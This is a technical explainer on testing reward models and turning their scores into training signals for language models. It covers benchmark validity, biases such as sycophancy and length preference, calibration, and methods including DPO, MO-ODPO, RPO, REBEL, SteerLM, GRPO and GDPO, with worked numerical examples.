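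In a smaller comparison, Wang, He and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with three reward models that share a backbone, so lineage did not vary. The three were ArmoRM, the single-score model that ArmoRM was built from, and their own model, which outputs a distribution of scores. ArmoRM scored highest on RewardBench 2 (66.5, against 62.9 for the single-score model and 65.6 for their own), but the policy trained with it scored lowest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (71.5, against 73.6 and 74.8).

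Perhaps a benchmark closer to the intended use would predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for personal preferences. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good answers to a user's question, only one of which covers what that user wanted. The best model reached 75.9 per cent accuracy in its strongest domain. The reward models did not normally see the user's history, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with what most people want. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it.

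Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between a model's rank on their benchmark and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.26 for sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised test sets. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so these results are weak evidence for their claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy do not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only six models to rank. The comparison also favours their benchmark, because the AI judge that graded the final responses used the same personal criteria as the benchmark.

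### Biases that an average hides

Two reward models can be equally accurate but make very different errors. Random errors partly cancel out over many training examples, but a consistent preference for padding or jargon pushes every update in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five such preferences: for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

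The researchers took 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by padding it or turning prose into a list, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public data collection, and three general language models acting as judges.

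The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For vagueness and jargon the figure was above 50 per cent, worse than chance. For lists it was only about 15 per cent, even though the models chose the list version 89.5 per cent of the time, because people usually liked the list too. A strong preference for a feature is therefore an error only where people don't share it. The overall figure is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary responses, since the researchers built the test pairs to isolate known weaknesses.

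Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of a feature predicted which response won. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so features that people slightly disliked tended to raise the score. Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5 per cent. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified some of these modest patterns.

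Further training on pairs whose rejected response had an added bias reduced disagreement with human judgement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The average score on the original RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed both the original fault and the partial repair.

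Results on social bias are more mixed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares the original RewardBench scores of 24 models with their social behaviour. Higher-scoring models were better at recognising safe and moral answers (a correlation of 0.80). They were also more likely to favour sentences that went against racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance in a group of this size. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same family of base models, so the base model may explain them better than the benchmark score does.

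An overall bias score can look neutral when opposite biases cancel out. One popular reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in about 49 per cent of all pairs. The share was 36 per cent for gender and 42 per cent for occupation, but 57 per cent for race and 60 per cent for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite.

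Results also depend on how the model is tested. ArmoRM appeared neutral when the researchers changed only the pronouns in a sentence, but on the stereotype test it scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in only about a third of the gender pairs. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39 per cent to nearly 100 per cent when the prompt specified the kind of answer required. A developer should therefore use the same prompt format in the test as in training.

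### Testing a reward model before training

Public benchmarks can rule out very poor reward models, but the PPO results show that a developer also needs to test the reward model on responses from the policy being trained. The prompts should come from the planned training set, and the current policy should write two responses to each, because these are the comparisons the reward model will have to make. Accuracy may be lower than on a benchmark, since two responses from one policy probably differ less than responses from different models. The developer should repeat the test once training has noticeably changed the policy's responses.

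At least three people should judge each pair, with the responses shown in random order and ties allowed. The rate at which two annotators agree is a standard for the reward model's agreement with any one of them. If the reward model agrees with a single annotator 72 per cent of the time and two annotators agree 75 per cent of the time, there is little room for improvement on those pairs. If two annotators agree 90 per cent of the time, the same 72 per cent means the reward model is making many avoidable errors.

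Each entry in a reward vector needs its own standard. An accuracy of 75 per cent could be respectable for helpfulness, where people often disagree, but poor for harmlessness, where they seldom do. A safety score also needs a test of whether its sign is right. The developer should report results by type of prompt and add edited pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, so that the average doesn't hide a bias towards length or flattery.

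The next check is calibration, meaning whether the gaps between scores correspond to the right probabilities. The developer groups the pairs by the size of the gap and counts how often people chose the higher-scoring response. An invented example:

| Gap between scores | Predicted by Bradley-Terry (%) | Observed human choices (%) | Predicted after multiplying gaps by 0.4 (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
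| 0.5 | 62 | 55 | 55 |
| 1.0 | 73 | 60 | 60 |
| 2.0 | 88 | 69 | 69 |

This reward model ranks pairs better than chance but is overconfident. Multiplying every score gap by 0.4 corrects the probabilities without changing the rankings, so accuracy stays the same. The developer should choose the factor on one part of the data and check it on another. The factor applies only to this reward model, because each model has its own scale. If agreement with people does not rise with the gap, no factor will make the gaps a useful measure of confidence.

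A measure of a reward model's confidence can show which of its labels to trust. The reward model built by Wang, He and colleagues samples 32 scores for each response, and the more the scores of two responses overlap, the more uncertain the comparison between them. Setting aside the most uncertain 30 per cent of one benchmark's helpfulness pairs raised accuracy from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent.

The number of pairs determines how precise the result is. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

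1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the reward model agrees with people on 280 of 400 pairs, p is 0.70 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21 / 400), or 4.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 65.5 to 74.5 per cent. The Wilson formula, which is more reliable for small samples and for accuracies near 0 or 100 per cent, gives 65.3 to 74.3. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 900 pairs. With three judgements per pair, at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, they would cost at least $2,700. A three-point margin in each of several domains would require about 900 pairs per domain.

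Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, of 400 pairs, only the first model is right on 50 and only the second is right on 30. The first is then five percentage points more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 9.4 points. If each model had scored a different set of 400 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 6.4 points instead of 4.4, and the same difference could have been due to chance.

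All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. A reward model tends to judge pairs from the same prompt correctly or incorrectly together, so 900 pairs from 100 prompts carry less information than 900 pairs from 900 prompts. If prompts repeat, the developer can estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole prompts at random with replacement many times and recalculating the accuracy each time. Li, Huang and colleagues resampled whole questions in this way to estimate the uncertainty in their model rankings.

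## Turning scores into preference pairs, margins and conditioning tags

Once a reward model has passed its tests, the developer has to turn its scores into labels that an update can use. The simplest label is a preference pair. A margin also records the difference between the two scores, while a conditioning tag describes the response in the text of the policy's prompt.

### Pairing the best response with the worst

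The training program takes several scored responses to one prompt, labels the highest-scoring one "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected", and drops the rest. In the running example, B (quality score 0.85) is chosen and D (0.50) is rejected. B is unsafe, and preventing it from being chosen requires the safety score, which a later section covers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pair with this loss:

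loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − β ln[π(D)/π_ref(D)])

Here π(B) is the probability that the policy gives response B for this prompt, and π_ref(B) is the reference policy's probability for it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

The loss comes from the penalised reward described in the first section. For any set of scores r, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

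π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Any policy therefore implies a score for each response, which depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered that response's probability relative to the reference policy. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss needs no separate KL penalty because it already contains the reference policy.

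Before the first update the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training makes B 1.5 times as likely as before and D half as likely. With β = 0.1, the implied gap is 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, and the loss drops to 0.640. The loss would be the same if B became half as likely and D one sixth as likely. The DPO loss depends only on the relative change, so a chosen response can lose probability during training.

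*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for stored human labels. It reported results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning. It left open whether a slight decline in one of its runs was due to overoptimisation.

### The 2024 recipe

Dong and colleagues combined DPO with best-against-worst pairing in an online loop. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on example answers, then ran three rounds with 20,000 new prompts each. In every round:

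1. The current policy wrote several responses to each prompt (the paper gives eight in one place and 16 in another). Half were at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, a setting that favours likelier words.
2. A single-score reward model ranked the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The researchers dropped pairs with identical responses.
3. DPO trained the policy for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy and β at 0.1.

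Each round continued from the previous round's policy. Restarting from the original model would have doubled the training time, and the researchers saw no downside to skipping the restart.

The table compares the resulting model with the starting model and with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is the length-adjusted percentage of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

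| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three online rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses makes the label more reliable when the reward model's errors are random, because a large score gap is less likely to have the wrong sign. But it makes the label less reliable when the reward model has a consistent bias. If the model overscores long responses, for example, the longest response is more likely to be chosen and the shortest rejected, so the pair reflects the bias more strongly than two random responses would.

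Dong and colleagues found that their reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.06 with response length, compared with 0.19 for another, UltraRM-13B. Training with UltraRM-13B produced longer answers (averaging 745, against 656) and a lower AlpacaEval 2 score (20.7, against 31.3). The two reward models also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then subtracted 0.001 from the score for every character, so 1,000 extra characters lowered it by one point. Average length fell to 382 and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 38.1, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. Such corrections change which responses form the pair. In the running example, the verbosity correction with a multiple of 0.4 would replace the pair B over D with A over D.

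The recipe's benchmark results are dated, but its pairing method is still in use. In one experiment in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) score ten responses with ArmoRM and pair the best with the worst. Many developers, however, now skip the pairing and use the scores directly as rewards, as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron-Cascade*. Some also no longer keep the same reference policy throughout training.

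Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each online round. A 70-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting point was 85.5 per cent after one round and 93.8 per cent after three. Part of that gain may come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every round reached its optimum, three such rounds would have the same result as one round with the penalty's weight, β, at a third of its value.

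A preference pair keeps only the order of two scores, so a scoring error has no effect unless it reverses that order. A reversed pair trains the model toward the worse response, with as much weight as a correct pair. Pairs also don't show when all the responses were bad, because the best one is still labeled as chosen. They suit a developer who trusts the reward model's rankings but not the size of its score differences. They also save memory, because the reward model can finish scoring before training begins.

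### Pairs with variable weights

With a reward vector, fixed weights produce a policy with one balance between the qualities. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, instead trained one policy that adjusts its balance on request. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1, rounded to one decimal place, such as 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness.
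2. Write the weights into the prompt, in a line before the user's text.
3. Let the current policy write two responses to this extended prompt.
4. Score both responses on every quality. The reward models receive the original prompt without the weights, so the weights cannot influence the scores.
5. Add up each response's scores using the weights.
6. Label the response with the higher total chosen, then update the policy with the DPO loss on the extended prompt.

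Responses C and D show what the policy can learn from this. If helpfulness has weight w and correctness has 1 − w, their totals are

C: 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w

D: 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

C wins only when 0.2 is greater than 0.3w, so w must be below two thirds. At 0.6, C leads by 0.54 to 0.52. At 0.7, D leads by 0.54 to 0.53. The same two responses therefore get opposite labels under different weights, and the policy has to use the line in the prompt to predict which label is right. Every other pair among the four has the same winner at all weights, so those pairs teach the policy to write better answers but not to respond to the weights.

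Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two tasks. One was dialogue, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with scores for overall quality and for whether the post supported the summary. Both pairs of scores tended to conflict. The policies were two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the researchers compared MO-ODPO with four other adjustable methods:

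- Rewarded Soups trains a separate policy for each quality by reinforcement learning, then averages their parameters according to the weights.
- ODPO Soups does the same with policies trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL writes the weights into the prompt, but trains by reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context writes expected scores into the prompt and fine-tunes on selected responses.

The researchers set each policy to 11 weightings and plotted the average scores. MO-ODPO's curve lay above every other method's except that of ODPO Soups. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each single quality, but its compromises between qualities were worse because each of its component policies did badly on the quality it had not been trained for.

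These curves use scores from the same reward models that trained the policies, so the researchers added a separate judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A method won a comparison only if it was better on one quality and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than the baselines'. Its lead was smallest over P-MORL, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from putting the weights in the prompt and less from DPO.

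The results also depended on how the researchers drew the weights. In dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. In summarisation, drawing mostly even weights made the policy write similar summaries whatever the prompt asked for. The best setting differed between the tasks, so a developer has to check that the policy's behaviour changes across the whole range of weights. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that, even then, the weights guide the result but don't guarantee it.

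The label records which response has the higher weighted total, so a wrong score matters most when the totals are close. If the reward model overrated D's correctness by 0.1, D's total would become 0.5 + 0.1w, and C would win only when w was below one half. The policy would then receive the wrong label for every weight between one half and two thirds, and would learn to favour D where it should favour C.

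### Choosing fixed or variable weights

Fixed weights are the better choice when everyone will use the policy with the same balance of qualities. Only one setting then needs testing, whereas an adjustable policy can fail differently at each setting. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two qualities, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

If a few fixed balances are enough, the developer can train one policy for each. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, designed a form of DPO for this purpose, called MODPO. It needs preference pairs for only one quality and uses reward models for the others. For correctness pairs and a helpfulness model, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is

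loss = −ln σ(implied gap / 0.6 − (0.4 / 0.6) × helpfulness gap)

The implied gap is the one in the DPO loss. Suppose the label prefers C to D for correctness. C is 0.1 less helpful, so the last term adds 0.067 inside the brackets, and the loss requires a weaker preference for C than correctness alone would. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the target for the implied gap is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.08, which equals the difference between the two weighted totals.

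Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with weighted rewards while using about a third of the compute. Part of the saving comes from training on stored pairs, since the policy doesn't have to generate new responses. The total compute still grows with each additional balance between objectives.

Variable weights make sense when users want different balances, or when the developer expects to change the balance after training. They don't suit a quality that nobody should be able to lower, such as harmlessness, because a user who can edit the prompt can set its weight to zero.

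### Keeping the size of the gap

DPO treats B over D, with a gap of 0.35, exactly like C over D, with a gap of 0.05. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which NVIDIA introduced in 2024 and Sun and colleagues extended, keeps the difference. Its loss measures the distance between two gaps:

loss = distance(β ln[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)], c × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])

The first is the policy's implied gap, and the second is the reward model's gap multiplied by a scale c that the developer chooses. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the loss for the first pair is smallest when the ratio of B's probability to D's is about 33 times (e^3.5) its value under the reference policy. For the second pair, the loss is smallest when the ratio of C's probability to D's is only 1.65 times (e^0.5) its reference value. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of RPO in which the target gap is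 infinite, so a larger implied gap always lowers the DPO loss.

They tested two distances. One is half the squared difference between the gaps. The other converts each gap into a winning probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities. With the second distance, B is preferred to D with a probability of 59 per cent and C to D with 51 per cent, whereas DPO would treat both preferences as certain.

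For the experiment, a reward model with 340 billion parameters took the place of human judgement. It supplied the training scores and also judged the finished policies. The offline pairs combined the best of several responses with a random one. The table gives win rates against the starting model on prompts from AlpacaEval:

| Loss | Responses | 8B policy (%) | 70B policy (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
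| DPO | 2, offline | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| RPO, KL distance | 2, offline | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| RPO, squared distance | 2, offline | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| RPO, KL distance | 4, offline | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| RPO, squared distance | 4, offline | 63.8 | 73.4 |
| RPO, KL distance | 4, online | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| RPO, squared distance | 4, online | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Keeping the gap didn't clearly improve on DPO with offline pairs, and with the squared distance it made results worse. One possible reason is that the squared distance penalizes any mismatch, even when the gaps are very large. The KL distance treats gaps of 5 and 8 almost the same, because both mean a preference of over 99 per cent. Online training helped both versions, but the researchers didn't run DPO online, so we can't tell from the table whether RPO would beat it there. The larger policies also had only one run each.

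These scores were correct by definition, because the model that produced them was also used for the final evaluation. Most of the online gain disappeared with a reward model trained only on preference pairs, as a later section describes.

Scoring errors affect gaps and pairs differently. If the reward model gives D 0.56 when the correct score is 0.50, the pair label switches from C over D to D over C, but the RPO target moves only from 0.05 to −0.01. If the model instead overrates B by 0.30, the label B over D stays correct, but the target rises from 0.35 to 0.65, which corresponds to making B about 665 times as likely relative to D instead of 33 times. Gaps are therefore safer for near-ties, while pairs are safer when a few scores may be far too high. A developer should choose gaps only after checking their calibration against human choices, and could cap the largest ones.

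### Regression to relative reward

REBEL, a method from 2024, also fits the policy to the score gap, but measures the change from the policy that wrote the responses, π_t:

loss = ((1/η) × (ln[π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)] − ln[π(y₂)/π_t(y₂)]) − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])²

A larger η allows a bigger change in each round. With η = 1, a gap of 0.35 multiplies the probability of B relative to D by 1.42. The next round's change is measured from the updated model, so the formula limits each step but not the total distance from the original model.

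Sahu and Wells adapted REBEL for cases where users' preferences differ from those in training. Their versions minimise the loss on the worst mixture of examples that stays close to the actual sample. One gives each example a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), so with τ = 1 an example with a loss of 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1. The chi-squared version concentrates on examples whose loss exceeds a threshold that the program recalculates at every step. A third adds a penalty for losses that change sharply when the example changes slightly.

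They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a mixture of two emotion scores, weighted 10 per cent anger and 90 per cent fear, then tested it on every other mixture. The reward from DPO and ordinary REBEL fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the training weights, while the chi-squared version kept a high reward throughout. A developer who knows that the weights may be wrong but doesn't need an adjustable policy could use the chi-squared version instead of writing the weights into the prompt.

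In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on mixtures of two scores at a time from ArmoRM's reward vectors. They measured five scores, three of which were not used in training. The robust versions did better than DPO and ordinary REBEL on those three, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because ArmoRM's scores overlap.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained policies on the best and worst of ten responses according to ArmoRM's final score. They then took human preference pairs from another dataset and counted how often training had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one:

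| Method | 8B policy (%) |
|---|---:|
| DPO | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Robust DPO, KL version | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| Robust REBEL, KL version | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Robust REBEL, chi-squared version | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Keeping the gap added about two points, and robustness added another two or three. But the test measures how the policies rank other models' responses, not the quality of the policies' own responses.

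The theory behind the method assumes that errors in the score gap average out to zero. Regression can then recover the true gap from enough examples, but it can't remove a consistent bias. The robust versions may make bad scores more influential, since an example with a badly wrong gap often has a high loss and so gets more weight. They suit a developer who expects preferences to shift and has already removed the worst scoring errors.

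### Writing scores or directions into the prompt

A conditioning tag is text in the prompt that describes the response the policy should write. MO-ODPO's line of weights is one example. SteerLM, a method from 2023, instead puts each response's scores in the prompt and fine-tunes the policy to reproduce the response. For response D, the prompt would include a tag such as "helpfulness 0.60, verbosity 0.50". After training, users put the scores they want in the prompt. SteerLM keeps the whole score vector and uses every response, good or bad, without forming pairs.

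However, a user can ask for scores that no response could achieve. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A few words may not be enough for a very helpful summary, and the policy saw no such case in training, so its answer is hard to predict.

Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts a direction in the prompt instead. A direction is a pair of weights whose squares add up to 1, and a negative weight asks for less of a quality. The direction (0.8, −0.6) asks the policy to maximise 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. Some response is always best by that measure, so the request can't be impossible. Applied to the running example, three directions select three different responses:

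| Direction (helpfulness, verbosity) | A | B | C | D | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| (0.90, −0.44) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | A |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.07 | C |

The researchers applied this to Mistral-7B, an open model. They drew five directions for each prompt, and the policy generated 16 responses for each direction. They kept the response with the highest weighted score, added the direction to the prompt and fine-tuned the policy on that response, with no rejected response. They ran four rounds, each starting from the original fine-tuned model. They alternated between two halves of the prompts to keep the policy from repeating memorised answers. To limit forgetting, they also included original responses from the dataset, which made up about 15 per cent of the training data.

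The final policy offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or a DPO-trained version of the same model, according to the reward model's own scores. On AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

Selecting one response discards the scores of the other 15, though the prompt still contains the direction. A wrong score can therefore pair a response with the wrong request. If the reward model gave B a verbosity of 0.70 instead of 0.90, B would win under the direction (0.90, −0.44), and the policy would learn to answer a request for some brevity with the longest of the four responses. With SteerLM, the same error would give B the wrong verbosity tag, but the other three responses would keep their correct tags. If the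 reward model underrated the verbosity of every response, users could partly compensate by asking for a lower number.

Score tags suit a developer who has many rated responses and whose users will ask for score combinations similar to those in the data. Directions are better for open-ended requests but require generating many responses for each one kept. Both methods use ordinary fine-tuning, which is simpler than DPO because it needs no reference policy. But neither directly lowers the probability of a bad response, so preference pairs are better for a developer who mainly wants to remove a specific fault.

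## Using scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the scores without first using them to form preference pairs. The update raises or lowers the probability of every response in a prompt's group, according to how its score compares with the group's average. This includes the middle-scoring responses, which are left out when only the best and worst are paired.

### From a score to an update

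Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method from 2024, converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the sum of each response's advantage times its log-probability. All four quality scores in the running example are positive, so without subtracting the mean, the update would push up the probability of every response, including the worst. The scores have a mean of 0.6625 and a standard deviation of 0.143. The last column shows the result of an idealised small step from equal probabilities, which multiplies each probability by e^(0.1 × advantage) and rescales them to total 100 per cent.

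| Response | Quality score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Probability after the step (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.75 | 0.0875 | 0.61 | 26.4 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.1875 | 1.31 | 28.4 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.1125 | −0.79 | 23.0 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.1625 | −1.14 | 22.2 |

A response's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. As with preference pairs, the best of four bad responses is still reinforced. If all four scores are equal, there is no update. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a group with scores ten times closer together gets the same advantages, so small scoring errors on near-ties can have a large effect.

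An error in one score also changes the other advantages. If the reward model overrated B by 0.30, B's advantage would rise to 1.61 and A's would fall from 0.61 to 0.05. A method called GOPO avoids this by using only the ranks of the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it does so because a reward model trained on comparisons learns which responses are better, not by how much. Normalising the ranks in the example would give advantages of 0.45, 1.34, −0.45 and −1.34, whether or not B was overrated. But C and D would be 0.89 apart instead of 0.35, although their quality scores are almost equal.

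PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. Both methods limit how far one batch can move the policy. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the response, and typically remove the incentive for further change once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The limit matters only when training reuses a batch for several updates. A run like *Nemotron-Cascade* discards each batch after one update, so the ratio is still 1 and the limit has no effect.

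### Adding rewards on different scales

The obvious way to include safety is to subtract the cost from the quality score. In the example, that lets the cost decide almost everything, because costs range over 5 points and quality scores over only 0.35. The table compares this raw sum with the result of normalising quality and negative cost separately, then adding the two advantages:

| Response | Quality score | Negative cost | Raw sum | Quality advantage | Safety advantage | Sum of advantages |
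|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.75 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.85 | −1 | −0.15 | 1.31 | −1.39 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.55 | 4 | 4.55 | −0.79 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | −1.14 | −0.28 | −1.41 |

The raw sum ranks C first, as the safety score alone would. Normalising the scores before summing them ranks A first, but it also ranks the unsafe response B above D, which is safe. Normalising subtracts the group's mean safety score, so zero no longer separates safe responses from unsafe ones, and D gets a negative safety advantage because it is less safe than the group's average.

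Changing the weight on the safety advantage doesn't solve this, because no weight puts A first and B last. A stays first only if the weight is below 1.26, and B drops below D only if it is above 2.2. That ranking requires a different kind of rule, such as the one in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), which maximises one objective while holding the others above set thresholds.

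*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower part of the scale problem. In its example of three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total and so largely determines the number GRPO divides by. The paper replaces that divisor with one based on the correlations between rewards. Every response in a group is still divided by the same number, so their order doesn't change, and C would still come first in the earlier example. The developer must still put the rewards on sensible scales before adding them.

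### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, a method NVIDIA published in January 2026, normalises each reward separately within the group. It then adds the results using weights set by the developer, and normalises the total across the whole batch so that its size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The open-source training library TRL offers GDPO as a setting.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also addresses lost information. Suppose two responses can each earn 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so before the batch step it gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. But separate normalisation doesn't recover every distinction. If three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the advantages cancel under equal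 weights, although the paper presents this as a case that GDPO resolves.

In a tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs when trained with GDPO and 30.2 per cent when trained with GRPO. It used the correct format in 80.7 per cent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Some developers use a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, but the policy trained with that variant never produced the correct format.

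The maths experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| Policy | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, GDPO (%) | Too long before (%) | Too long, GRPO (%) | Too long, GDPO (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
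| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both counts, but accuracy still fell below its starting level in all three policies. The length reward was easier to earn. When training the smallest policy, both methods reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

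Changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. When a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GDPO reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above its starting point, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

Other teams have found smaller benefits. Hu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on four coding benchmarks at four model sizes. Their average scores differed by at most 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters. At each size, CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than the better of the two.

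### What separate normalisation distorts

Normalising each reward separately gives a reward more influence on prompts where it hardly varies. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by its spread on that prompt. This can be a serious fault for a safety score. Costs of −4.00, −4.01, −4.02 and −4.03 produce practically the same safety advantages as costs of +5, +2, −1 and −4, but the first four responses are equally safe for practical purposes, so the policy is learning from noise.

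A safe-or-unsafe label has the opposite problem, because the safety advantage is zero whenever all the responses to a prompt get the same label. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a reward's share of the training signal under GDPO is proportional to the share of prompts on which it varies. With equal weights, if responses differ in safety on 5 per cent of prompts and in helpfulness on all of them, safety supplies about a twentieth as much signal as helpfulness, measured by squared advantages.

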